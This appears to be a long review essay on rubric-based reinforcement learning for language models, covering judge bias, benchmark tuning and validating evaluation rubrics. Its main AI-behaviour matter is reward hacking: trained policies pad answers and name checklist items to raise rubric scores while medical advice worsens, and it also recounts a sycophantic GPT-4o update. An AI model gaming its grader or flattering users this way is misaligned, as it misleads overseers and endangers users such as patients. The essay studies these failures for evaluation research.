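The gap is normally negative. At $\Delta = -0.1$, removing the rubric makes each token about 10% less probable on average. As the gap approaches zero, the policy writes nearly the same thing without the rubric as it would with the rubric in its prompt.

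Within each of the four runs, the gap correlated with the panel's reward at 0.91 to 0.97. Any two curves that rise smoothly will correlate highly, so the timing of their peaks is better evidence. In every run, the gap and the panel's reward peaked within 100 steps of each other. With the weak judge, both peaked in the middle of training while the training reward peaked near the end, so a team could use the gap to decide when to stop training.

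The team can't use the gap to judge whether the rubric is any good, because the gap is measured against the policy's own reading of that rubric. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept closing until the last checkpoint, but judges who did not see the rubric preferred the untrained model.

In the same experiment, the panel gave the untrained model 0.75 on medical prompts when its instructions included the rubric and 0.25 when they did not. Without the rubric in its instructions, the model trained with the weak judge did not score above 0.38 at any point in training. The untrained model could therefore already satisfy most criteria once it knew them, and much of what training adds may be skill at guessing which criteria a checklist is likely to include.

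### Removing the rubric

To test the rubric instead of the judge, Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical policy trained with the strong judge and compared its answers with the untrained model's on 500 prompts. The same panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, and the untrained model on 78.4% when it did not. On the 432 prompts where both methods produced a winner, these figures were 86% and 82%. On 304 of those prompts, the panel preferred the trained policy with the rubric and the untrained model without it.

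The panel also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric. The table below includes a second comparison, on HealthBench conversations.

| Quality | Training-type prompts: untrained | Trained | HealthBench: untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | 4.60 | 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | 4.78 | 4.36 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | 5.42 | 4.04 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | 5.82 | 5.56 |
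| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | 5.11 | 5.14 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | 4.64 | 4.41 |

Over the same run, the policy's HealthBench score rose from 0.214 to 0.316, so a team that reported only this score would have announced a relative improvement of 47%. When the panel compared answers without a rubric, it preferred the untrained model's answer in 407 HealthBench conversations and the trained policy's in 311. The margin was much narrower than on the training-type prompts, but the panel still preferred the model with the lower benchmark score.

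The "rubric-free" judges still had criteria. Their instructions listed the five qualities in the table, two of which, conciseness and relevance, count against padding. The judges also had to rank a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Other instructions might have produced a smaller reversal. The fall in factual correctness is also hard to interpret, because the rating scale counts errors per answer and longer answers have more room for them. Across checkpoints, answers that met more of the "contains X" criteria had more incorrect claims (a correlation of 0.20) but no larger share of incorrect claims (−0.01). The trained policy may be about as accurate per sentence as before but write many more sentences, and any wrong one can still harm a patient who acts on it.

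The rubrics' criteria probably explain this. The researchers had a language model classify 12,956 of them. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, made up 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that require claims to be correct, or something to be absent, made up 8.6%. The imbalance is understandable, since nobody can list every possible error in advance.

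Training changed the policy accordingly. It went from satisfying 27.6% of "contains X" criteria to 42.5%, and from 25.6% to 60.4% of those for safety disclaimers. On the other criteria, it slipped from 51.6% to 49.6%. Its answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. HealthBench's own criteria are less lopsided (76.1% and 22.5%), which may be why the reversal was milder on its conversations, although they also differ in other ways.

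Training with a stronger judge reduced the drop in overall quality but did not eliminate it. In medicine, overall quality fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 points with the weak judge and 0.31 with the strong one, and even the best science policy won only 37.6% of rubric-free comparisons with the model it started from.

Each of these settings had one training run, so how much the results would vary with a new seed is unknown. A panel of language models made all the comparisons, and its members could share a bias against long answers that doctors or patients do not have. The link to "contains X" criteria is a correlation, and Mahmoud and colleagues did not retrain with more weight on errors to see whether the reversal disappeared.

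### Criteria that played no part in training

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a similar reversal using written criteria, with three training runs per setting. The study trained Qwen3-4B on medical prompts and rubrics from the public dataset RubricHub, then tested the trained model on two groups of HealthBench criteria. The criteria written for each conversation produce the score that papers usually report, which this paper calls coverage. The physician-consensus criteria recur across conversations and assess whether the answer gets the main decision right for that user. For example, one requires an emergency referral to be clear instead of buried in text.

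Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while the score on the consensus criteria fell from 54.1 to 26.0. DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded both, so a change of judge can't explain the difference. Training used neither group of criteria, and both come from HealthBench's physicians. Two teams could therefore test the same policy on different parts of the benchmark and report opposite results.

For example, the trained policy answered the shortest prompt, "My baby has a fever," with 10,890 characters and failed both consensus criteria for the case. One of them requires that a referral not be so wordy that it distracts the user from seeking care.

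The sizes of these changes depend on the judge, though the consensus score fell under all three. With Doubao-lite, which is from the same family as the training judge, coverage rose 17.7 points and the consensus score fell only 8.2. With GPT-5.6-luna, the consensus score fell from 33.7 to 14.4. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's grades matched those of HealthBench's physicians almost as well as the physicians' grades matched one another (0.62 against 0.65, on a measure that balances both kinds of error), but it did worse on complex responses (0.45 against 0.57).

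### What adding up the criteria does

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute their reversal to what rubrics leave out. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* puts much of the blame on the weighted sum, in which each criterion earns a fixed share of the reward no matter how hard it is to meet. A policy can therefore make up for missing an emergency by adding reminders to rest and drink water.

The alternative is to group related criteria and pay for a group only when all of its criteria hold. If the policy meets criterion $i$ with probability $p_i$, independently of the others, the expected reward from a group with share $W$ of the total weight is $W\prod_i p_i$. Its slope with respect to one criterion is

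$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[R]}{\partial p_i} = W \prod_{j\neq i} p_j$$

In a rubric with a single group of three equally weighted criteria, a policy might meet two easy criteria 80% of the time and a critical one 10% of the time. In a weighted sum, raising the rate for any criterion by 10 percentage points adds 0.033 to the expected reward. With grouping, the same rise adds 0.008 for an easy criterion (0.1 × 0.8 × 0.1) and 0.064 for the critical one (0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8), so the policy gains most by improving on the criterion it meets least often.

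Before training, the researchers measured the reward's incentives by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 medical prompts and recording the change in reward on a 100-point scale. Under the weighted sum, naming a checklist item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by 0.9. That drop is no larger than noise, since a paraphrase that kept the meaning moved the reward by about 1 point. When the same criteria had to be met in groups, naming an item did not raise the reward.

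They then trained policies with different versions of the reward. Their method, ProRubric, uses a language model to merge each checklist into two to five paragraphs. Each paragraph ends with a condition that voids it, such as delaying urgent care.

| Training | Coverage | Consensus criteria | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 54.1 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 | 11,700 |
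| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 | 6,800 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria weighted up | 32.0 | 25.3 | 12,400 |
| Weighted sum, policy held close to its starting point | 28.4 | 49.3 | 4,100 |
| Same criteria, in groups that must hold together | 33.8 | 34.9 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one overall rating from 1 to 10 | 34.9 | 36.7 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 | 9,800 |

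Length alone does not explain the fall in the consensus score. Answers that were 42% shorter scored almost the same on the consensus criteria, while policies trained on an overall rating gave answers almost as long as those of the weighted-sum policies and scored 10.7 points higher. Keeping the policy close to its starting point preserved the consensus score, but mainly by preventing the policy from learning much.

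Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the loss, and ProRubric recovered 38%. The overall rating, the implicit aggregation that Gunjal and colleagues had found stronger, did as well as ProRubric without any rewriting. So the evidence favours abandoning the plain sum in medicine, but it doesn't favour ProRubric's particular method.

When the researchers added a fixed criterion to the weighted sum, that the answer should address the question, stay in scope and suit the asker, the consensus score rose to 34.2, nearly as high as with grouping. They left this criterion out of ProRubric because it is almost the same as the consensus criteria. Adding it would probably improve a team's policy, but the consensus criteria would no longer provide independent evidence of the improvement. The same problem partly applies to ProRubric, since its designers built it to repair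 the failure that these criteria measure.

### A cautious starting point

ProRubric's 36.8 is still well below the untrained model's 54.1, but the untrained model's score is hard to interpret, so the gap doesn't establish that training made the model worse. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes the untrained model's answers as conservative. They are short and miss most of what the physicians wanted for each case. A short reply that tells everyone to see a doctor can meet a criterion about clear referrals, since it contains little other advice to obscure the referral. Some of the drop may therefore come from the model attempting fuller answers after training.

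Scoring a fixed reply, such as "Please see a doctor today", on the consensus criteria would show how much of the 54.1 a model could get just by being cautious. If the fixed reply scored 45, we would learn little from the comparison with the untrained model, but if it scored 10, the untrained model must be getting many decisions right.

One result suggests that a 4-billion-parameter model can learn to cover more of what physicians ask for without getting worse at the main decision. The researchers also fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on RubricHub's example answers, each of which had the highest rubric score among six candidates. The resulting model scored 35.1 on HealthBench overall, up from 26.1 before training, and it also improved on the consensus criteria, where it scored 66.3. However, it lost 5.7 points on the medical exam questions in MedQA and 5.1 on GPQA-Diamond.

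### Writing, dialogue and science

The results were worst in medicine. The researchers repeated the experiment in three other domains and had two judges compare the trained and untrained models' answers without a rubric. The percentages below leave out ties and comparisons in which the judge's choice changed with the order of the answers. The last column shows the change in a 0-to-100 score based on four general criteria, such as answering the main request first and avoiding repetition.

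| Domain | DeepSeek-V4-Pro prefers untrained | GPT-5.6-luna prefers untrained | Change on general criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% | −28.9 |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% | −11.2 |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% | −7.1 |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% | +16.0 |

In writing, every measure favours the trained policy almost without exception. Training used the same weighted sum that did so much damage in medicine, so that sum can't be harmful everywhere. In dialogue, both judges lean toward the trained policy, though GPT-5.6-luna does so only slightly (99 comparisons to 81, with 114 ties or inconsistent verdicts).

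The science results show that a rubric-free verdict can depend on which model is the judge. Given the same answers, DeepSeek-V4-Pro almost always preferred the trained policy, while GPT-5.6-luna almost always preferred the untrained model. The trained policy's answers were more complete but also more repetitive. DeepSeek-V4-Pro apparently gave more weight to the completeness than to the extra length, and GPT-5.6-luna did not. A team that used only one of these judges would have reported either a large improvement or a large decline.

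*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* traces part of the pattern to how the criteria are written. Naming an item without discussing it raised scores by 7.3 points in medicine and 2.4 in dialogue, but had no detectable effect in writing or science, where a criterion might require an actual derivation. But adding relevant, unrequested material raised scores in all four domains, and by more in writing (18.9 points) than in science (10.8), although only writing improved. Extra material may be more useful in a story than in a reply to a worried parent. The paper leaves the question open, and four results can't separate the effect of the tasks from that of the rubrics because the domains differ in both.

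### Checking the tests against a known exploit

When two tests disagree, there is usually no way to know which is right. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* avoids this problem by using the deliberately biased judges mentioned earlier. The reward is an ordinary judge's score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever the answer shows a chosen feature, such as particular words, a blessing or praise for itself. Because the researchers know exactly what the policy should not have learned, they can check which benchmarks detect it.

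These are the results for Qwen3-4B trained on HealthBench prompts:

| Training | HealthBench | Arena-Hard | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.8 | 10.3 | 4.5 |
| No planted bias | 47.4 | 10.6 | 4.1 |
| Bonus for particular words | 44.4 | 10.5 | 4.0 |
| Bonus for blessings | 43.2 | 10.7 | 4.0 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 36.1 | 8.5 | 3.3 |

All three exploits were detectable on HealthBench, because each policy scored below the one trained without a planted bias. But two of them still scored above the untrained model. One of those two had learned to insert blessings into its medical advice, and a team with no unbiased run for comparison would have seen only a small improvement.

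Arena-Hard, in which a language model compares general chat answers, missed both of those exploits. In a parallel experiment on following instructions, the self-praising policy fell from 31.7 to 23.7 on an instruction-following test, yet it scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, above the 8.5 of the policy trained without a planted bias. The researchers suspect that some exploits happen to match the preferences of Arena-Hard's judge. An unchanged score on an unrelated benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a policy hasn't learned to exploit its rubric, particularly when another language model does the judging.

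### Tests from other fields, and tests without a judge

The same caution applies to *EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which trains a rubric generator alongside the policy so that the criteria get harder as the policy improves. It trains Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on 4,000 HealthBench conversations. The generator is rewarded partly for writing rubrics that resemble HealthBench's own, and partly for helping the policy revise its answers to score higher on HealthBench's rubrics. This design should therefore produce a gain on HealthBench-Hard whether or not the answers get better.

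The more informative tests are MT-Bench, which covers general conversation, and FollowBench, which covers instructions with many constraints. Ding and colleagues report that their policies also beat those trained with other rubric methods on these tests outside medicine. HealthBench's wording can hardly explain those gains. However, DeepSeek-V3.2 was the judge throughout training and evaluation, so the policies could have learned habits that it scores highly in more than one field. Ding and colleagues also report meaningful gains from a version that never uses HealthBench's rubrics in the reward. Resemblance to the benchmark is a less likely explanation for that version's gains, even on HealthBench, though its training conversations still come from HealthBench.

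Some tasks allow a test with no judge. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, trained Qwen3-1.7B to rewrite questions into better search queries. Experts at the investment firm Vanguard graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades. The researchers turned these explanations into a rubric with four criteria. The test measures how often the top three search results contain the answer and how high the answer ranks. A program can check both, and flattery or padding can't raise the score. The policy trained with the rubric beat those trained on pass-or-fail rewards by up to 6% on the first measure and 6.7% on the second.

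These gains look real, but the rubric may not have caused them. The reward combines the rubric score with a retrieval score based on whether the top results contain the answer and how high they rank, which is almost exactly what the test measures. The blended reward also produced fewer ties, giving different scores to the rewrites in 44% of groups, compared with 6.5% for a pass-or-fail reward. Comparing the policy with one trained on the retrieval score alone would show what the experts' criteria add.

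### What people preferred

Most of the evidence so far depends on language models grading one another's output. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) collected human judgments in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B to write research plans, using rubrics extracted from published papers. Over about 225 hours of work, machine-learning experts compared its plans with the original model's and preferred the trained model's for 70% of the research goals. The experts also approved 84% of the rubric criteria.

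This is the opposite of the medical result, in which the panel preferred the untrained model on 78.4% of prompts. The graders differed, but so did the task, and readers of a research plan probably value completeness more than a frightened parent seeking medical advice does. The study is good evidence that rubric training can produce answers that experts like better, but it doesn't show whether doctors would agree with the language models about the medical answers. Mahmoud and colleagues cite the same paper for the point that gains may not carry over to stronger evaluators when a model grades its own work in training.

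Experts can also notice a problem before anyone has a measure for it. In April 2025, OpenAI prepared an update to GPT-4o that did well in offline evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway, then withdrew it within days after users found that it flattered them and endorsed bad ideas. The training signals included users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so this was not a failure of a written rubric, but it shows that people's quick preferences can be wrong in the same direction as the metrics, since flattery is pleasant. The testers were right, but they had only a vague impression to set against favourable results. If they had compared the old and new models blind on a few hundred conversations, OpenAI could have measured their concern.

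## When the two explanations cannot be told apart

A blind comparison of two models is useful evidence only if the judges do not share the rubric's errors and the designers have not already tuned the rubric to those judges' preferences. When either condition fails, genuine improvement and benchmark tuning can produce the same results, and collecting more results of the same kind does not help tell them apart. The same problem arises when a team hides its failed versions, changes the rubric throughout training, tests only part of what matters, or has no agreed standard of quality.

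### Evaluators that share the rubric's errors

Suppose each judge's score for a response is the sum of its quality $Q$, a bias $C$ that all the judges share, and noise $e_j$ that is particular to judge $j$:

$$S_j = Q + C + e_j$$

Suppose the shared bias has variance 0.5 across responses and each judge's noise has variance 1. Averaging $n$ judges shrinks only the noise, so the error variance is $0.5 + 1/n$, which stays above 0.5 however many judges are used. It is 1.5 for one judge, 0.83 for three and 0.51 for a hundred.

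The errors of any two judges in this example have a correlation of 0.5/1.5, or 0.33. By a standard formula, $n$ judges whose errors have correlation $\rho$ give the same precision as $n/(1+(n-1)\rho)$ independent judges. Three judges here are therefore as precise as 1.8 independent ones, and even an unlimited number would be only as precise as 3.

The errors of real judges are about this dependent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine judges gave about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected from independent judges. When the nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the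 time. These tasks are simpler than grading by a rubric, but Kohli found that the judges were equivalent to a similar number of independent ones, 2.0, on pairs of chat responses from RewardBench.

Choosing better judges can make the problem worse. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which picked the right response in 91–93% of RewardBench pairs. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Polling one model repeatedly helps even less. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 among votes in juries that each used a single Qwen3 model.

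Adding prompts does remove shared errors that favour the old policy as often as the new one. It doesn't remove a shared preference for something the new rubric teaches, such as length. Averaged over enough judges and prompts, the measured gain is

$$\Delta S = \Delta Q + \Delta C$$

A 5-point benchmark gain could come entirely from better answers, or entirely from longer ones if the training rubric and the benchmark both favor length. Adding judges and prompts gives a more precise estimate of the total gain but can't show how much of it comes from each source.

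An estimate can also look more precise than it is. Hossain and colleagues compared two significance tests on samples of 100 response pairs. One test counted all ten judges' votes as independent, and the other counted each pair once. In up to 28% of samples, only the first test found a significant difference. Counting each pair once gives more realistic error bars but does not remove $\Delta C$ from the estimate.

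To separate the two terms, a team needs some verdicts from outside the group that shares the bias. Suppose a panel of models prefers the new policy on 70% of 300 pairs, and doctors who judge the same pairs prefer it on 50%. The doctors' figure has a standard error of about 3 points, so the 20-point gap would be clear, but a 4-point gap would not. Kohli cites a proof that when a model judge is no more capable than the model it grades, no correction method can cut the required amount of trusted data, such as the doctors' verdicts, by more than half.

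A team that suspects a bias toward a particular feature can also measure it by adding that feature to answers. *When the Judge Changes* describes doing this for length with a harmless padding string. The measured bias was 0.547 for the small Qwen3-1.7B and still about 0.13 for the much stronger MiniMax.

Mixing strong and weak judges is another partial remedy. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open judges to six frontier ones, the panel went from being equivalent to 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. But its majority vote was less accurate than that of the three frontier judges from different companies (91.5% versus 93.3%).

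### A test that has become part of the design

An independent test is good evidence because its result played no part in the design. Suppose a team asks ten doctors to compare each new policy with the old one, and revises the rubric whenever they prefer the old one. After six revisions, the doctors prefer the new policy. It may give better medical advice, or the team may have learned that these doctors like short paragraphs and a referral at the end. The doctors would prefer the new policy in either case, so their preference doesn't show which explanation is right.

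New prompts guard against overfitting from reusing test items, but here the doctors' tastes would carry over to the new prompts. Replacing the doctors helps only to the extent that the new doctors have different tastes.

A test that the team has already used to guide revisions can still provide evidence that a new rubric has failed, even after it has lost most of its power to confirm an improvement. If the doctors still prefer the old policy after six revisions aimed at pleasing them, the new rubric has probably failed, and the team can't blame the result on unfamiliarity with the test. To confirm an improvement, the team needs a test by other people that it has kept in reserve and will score only once.

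### Versions that nobody reported

Suppose a paper reports that a new rubric raised a policy's score by 2 points, with a standard error of 1, but no version of the rubric actually makes a difference. If the team tried only one version, the probability of a gain at least that large is 2.3%. If the team tried 20 versions with independent errors and published the best, the probability is 37%. With 30 versions, it is about one half. The published result looks the same in all three cases, so readers who don't know how many versions the team tried can't tell how surprising it is.

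If the team releases the rubric, outsiders can remove the effect of luck on the result by training new policies with the rubric and testing them on fresh prompts. But selecting rubrics by benchmark score will also have favoured those that suit the benchmark's judge and criteria, and that advantage will reappear in every replication that uses the same judge and criteria.

The rejected versions could have helped with this second problem. Suppose doctors rate the policies from all 20 versions without seeing the rubrics or the scores. If policies with higher benchmark scores also tend to get higher ratings, the benchmark is a reasonable guide to quality among rubrics of this kind. If scores and ratings are unrelated, the winner's score is weak evidence of its quality. A team that has deleted the other 19 policies can't make this comparison, because one policy isn't enough to estimate a relationship.

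Publishing a list of failures helps, but readers can't verify that the list is complete. An outside party would have to record the runs as they happen, or do the scoring itself and keep count.

### A rubric that changes along with the policy

Some methods revise the rubric during training in response to the policy's latest answers, so each rubric and policy depends on the earlier versions of both. Retraining with only the final rubric may then recover little of the gain, as the retraining test of *MetaRubric* showed.

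Even the training reward is hard to interpret, because its meaning changes from one step to the next. Here is an invented example, with average rewards:

| | Starting rubric | Final rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Final policy | 0.70 | 0.55 |

In the training log, the score rises from 0.40 to 0.55. The final policy scores 0.30 higher than the starting policy under the starting rubric and 0.25 higher under the final one, so the logged rise understates the improvement because the criteria became harder. If the criteria had become easier, the logged rise would have overstated it. A team can fill in this table by regrading saved responses, without further training.

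The table shows that the policy improved by both standards, but not which rubric trains better policies, because nobody trained a policy on either one alone. To find out whether the sequence of rubrics is valuable in itself, the team could save every rubric in order and train a fresh policy on them, without letting the new policy's answers change the rubrics. If the gain recurs over several such runs, others can reuse and test the sequence as a fixed artifact. If it doesn't, the gain probably depended on the rubrics being adapted to one particular policy. The team could then evaluate only the procedure, by running it repeatedly from the beginning and having outsiders test the resulting policies.

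Benchmark influence is also hard to remove from a changing rubric. If benchmark scores guided the third revision, every later rubric builds on that revision. Deleting a suspicious criterion at the end doesn't undo what the policy learned from it, or how the policy's answers then shaped the next revision. To remove the influence, the team would have to rerun training from the third revision onward without using the benchmark.

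### A benchmark that covers part of the goal

When the benchmark is the whole goal, as in the hospital contract described earlier, tuning toward it is impossible by definition. Usually, though, the benchmark covers only part of the goal. In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues model this as a game between an evaluator, who knows only some of the tasks that matter to society, and a developer, who wants a high score. The developer can specialise in the tested tasks without seeing any test questions, so they write that the problem "persists even with perfect contamination controls."

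A simplified version of their model has two skills, handling emergencies ($a$) and choosing doses ($b$). A policy has limited capacity, so $a^2 + b^2$ can't exceed 1. Patients need both skills equally, but the benchmark tests only emergency handling.

| Policy | Emergencies (tested) | Doses (untested) | Average for patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| New, balanced | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
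| New, specialised | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

The specialised policy has the best benchmark score and is the worst for patients. Fresh questions about emergencies, a search for copied items and a new judge would all leave its lead intact. Real models don't face such a strict trade-off, and training on one skill may improve the other. But a benchmark with no questions about doses can't show whether a model's dosing advice got better or worse.

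Truong and colleagues prove that when a fixed, published test omits some of the tasks that matter, there are cases in which the best-scoring model is not the best for society. They construct such a case by adding an untested task that matters a great deal and at which a lower-scoring model excels. The theorem shows that no way of scoring a fixed set of tasks can rule out such cases, but it doesn't show that every incomplete benchmark misleads.

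Their remedy is secrecy. The evaluator scores the model on one task, picked at random from a private set. The developer then has to train for everything the set might contain, which may include tasks the evaluator has never thought of. The loss to society is at most

$$4B \cdot \mathrm{TV}(\mu, \tilde\pi)$$

where $B$ is the largest difference between any two models' scores on a task, and $\mathrm{TV}$ is the total variation distance, from 0 to 1, between what society needs ($\mu$) and what the developer expects on the test ($\tilde\pi$). The loss can't exceed $B$ in any case, so the bound is informative only when this distance is below a quarter. The developer must therefore already have a fairly accurate idea of what society needs.

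Keeping a test private changes what developers train for, but the test still measures the same things. If it covers only emergencies, a higher score doesn't show that dosing has improved.

Secrecy also becomes less effective as developers learn from each round what kind of task to expect. In a simulation based on 48 models' answers to the MMLU-Pro test, the loss kept growing when the evaluator's choice of tasks stayed the same, but rose and then fell when the evaluator kept adding neglected kinds of tasks. The simulation did not involve real developers, and evaluators may not be able to add tasks as quickly as it assumes. Truong and colleagues note that HELM, a large public evaluation project, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years.

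They suggest that evaluators look for gaps by reviewing users' reports of failures and auditing what the tests cover. A medical team could list the kinds of questions its patients ask, mark which kinds any test covers, and limit its claims to those. A benchmark of emergencies can support the claim that a policy handles emergencies better, but not that it gives better medical advice in general.

### A goal on which people disagree

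Even a test with complete coverage needs some standard for a good answer. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, argue that emotional support has no stable standard. They put the correlation between human raters at about 0.45. They also cite evidence that disagreements follow raters' identity and culture, that raters favour longer answers, and that only about 5% of human evaluations in language research are repeatable. They therefore build a rubric and try to show that it is trustworthy without using human ratings. They use the rubric to evaluate models, not to train them, but they face the same question of whether revisions made it measure support better or fitted it to the models in their sample.

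They began with nine handwritten dimensions, each scored from 1 to 10. One, "advice restraint," concerns whether a model holds back advice when the user wants to be heard. A rule that removes highly correlated dimensions cut the nine to seven. An automated search then extended the rubric:

1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposes three changes, each of which adds a dimension, adds a training scenario or drops a dimension.
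2. The system calculates the fitness of the rubric and scenarios with each change.
3. It keeps the best change if fitness rises, and otherwise keeps the current version.
4. It stops after four rounds in a row without improvement.

The search ran for 11 rounds and accepted seven changes, four of which were new dimensions. Fitness is the product of four terms, each between 0 and 1:

$$F = D \times R \times T \times O$$

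- $D$, discrimination, is how far apart the rubric places models from the same family.
- $R$, reliability, is how consistent the scores are when the judge repeats its assessment.
- $T$, transfer, is discrimination on a held-out topic, relationship support.
- $O$, orthogonality, is how little the dimensions overlap, measured as one minus the share of variance that a single common factor explains.

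The product for the original nine dimensions is 0.154 × 0.929 × 0.140 × 0.289, or 0.0058. For the final eleven it is 0.0086, about 48% higher. Orthogonality also rose by 48%, from 0.289 to 0.428, so the other three terms together did not improve, and the rubric became less repetitive without getting better at separating models.

Huang and colleagues multiply the terms so that no change can succeed by sacrificing one of them. This blocks any change that drives a term to zero, but a change that cuts one term by 10% and raises another by 20% still increases the product by 8%.

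A more basic problem is that none of the four terms measures what users need. For example, a dimension that counted how often a model calls the user "friend" might separate models, give stable scores, work on other topics and overlap with nothing else in the rubric. The search could then accept it even if users found the habit irritating.

The held-out topic, relationship support, doesn't solve this problem. The search never adds training scenarios on that topic, but the transfer score helps pick the winner in every round, so the topic still influences the design. The paper also mentions, in a single clause, that selection can mislead. The researchers checked 31 more candidate dimensions, and none separated the models better than the seven-dimension core on data not used for selection. Gains on the selection data overstated the benefit about eightfold.

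### Certifying a rubric without human ratings

Huang and colleagues offer three "certificates" in place of human ratings, on the grounds that a rubric can't be expected to agree with people much better than people agree with one another. The first is reliability, meaning that judges from different model families rank the models similarly (an agreement coefficient of 0.91). The second is replication, in which five judge families reach correlations of 0.47 to 0.63 individually and about 0.84 as an ensemble. The third is historical calibration, in which judges released up to 17 months apart reproduce a known ordering of models by capability.

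The first two certificates measure agreement, which a shared bias would also produce, and both rely on the same five judges. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that judges with a common bias "will agree on a useless signal." The third certificate is an odd fit for their main finding that a model can be more capable without giving better emotional support, because a rubric that tracked only general capability would pass it.

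Huang and colleagues do test validity more directly. They gave one model five sets of instructions, so that it acted as an ideal supporter, a flatterer, an encyclopedia, an advice-pusher or a responder that always refuses and names a helpline. The scores matched 13 of 16 predictions about the four flawed responders. The three failures all concerned the refuser, which scored 2.0 on advice restraint even though it gives no advice. Huang and colleagues treat this as evidence for the rubric, because it distinguished warm restraint from cold deflection. They may well be right, but they arrived at this explanation after seeing the scores. If failed predictions support the rubric as much as successful ones, no result of this test could be evidence against it.

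Low agreement between individual raters also doesn't make human ratings useless. If two raters' scores have a correlation of 0.45, and their disagreements are otherwise unrelated, the average of ten raters has a reliability of

$$\frac{10 \times 0.45}{1 + 9 \times 0.45} \approx 0.89$$

If disagreements follow culture, a single average would hide them, but researchers could average within each group and report the groups separately.

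The paper's only human evidence comes from about 65 conversations in an existing dataset, in which one person supported another and rated their own performance. The rubric's scores correlated with these self-ratings at 0.40, or 0.15 on a measure that handles ties better. Self-ratings are a weak standard, so these correlations don't establish whether the rubric is valid.

### Four checks for tuning

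An appendix presents four pieces of evidence that the rubric was not merely fitted to the sampled models.

- Later versions of the rubric enlarged one known drop in performance, for GPT-4o, from 0.17 to 0.30 points and left most other changes between models about the same. Huang and colleagues argue that a tuned rubric would have enlarged all of them. But tuning can be selective too, and 0.13 points is a small change on a ten-point scale.
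- Judges applied the rubric to 74 human conversations that had played no part in building it, and their scores had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. This is again agreement among judges. Only three models allowed a comparison of rankings between the synthetic and human conversations, and the correlation there was 0.50.
- The researchers rebuilt the rubric twice, each time leaving out one company's models. The resulting rankings had correlations with the originals of 0.80 without Anthropic's models and 1.00 without OpenAI's. The second figure rests on three models, and a random ordering of three matches perfectly one time in six. The three models listed are also Claude models, not the OpenAI models that the researchers had left out.
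- Of nine dimensions, only advice restraint showed a pronounced rise and fall as models advanced, the pattern that Gao and colleagues found when optimisation goes too far. An overfitted rubric, the argument goes, would show it everywhere. But advice restraint also separated the models most in the original rubric, so a procedure that rewards separation would tend to keep a dimension like this.

Huang and colleagues say that none of the four is decisive alone, and that a sceptic could argue the search had learned to look selective. They write that only a study with human raters, with at least 30 conversations and three raters for each, would fully answer the objection. In one appendix they promise this study for the final version of the paper, but in another they say there is no such commitment.

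The researchers also list their reliance on one main judge as a limitation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced the headline scores, proposed the new dimensions and was one of the models tested. It scored itself 1.42 points higher than its predecessor on advice restraint, while GPT-5.4 put the improvement at 1.00 and GLM-5 at 0.38. The researchers report the outcomes of all ten hypotheses they recorded before collecting test data, but outsiders can't verify when they recorded them.

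The paper's main finding is better supported than the extended rubric because it concerns a dimension that the researchers wrote by hand before any scoring. From GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, advice restraint fell by 2.44 points, while the average over all nine dimensions fell by only 0.32. GPT-5 also offered unsolicited advice about 1.9 times as often as GPT-4.1, according to a rough word-based count. People who disagree about what good support is could still check that count by reading the conversations. Researchers could separately ask different groups of users whether less advice would be better.
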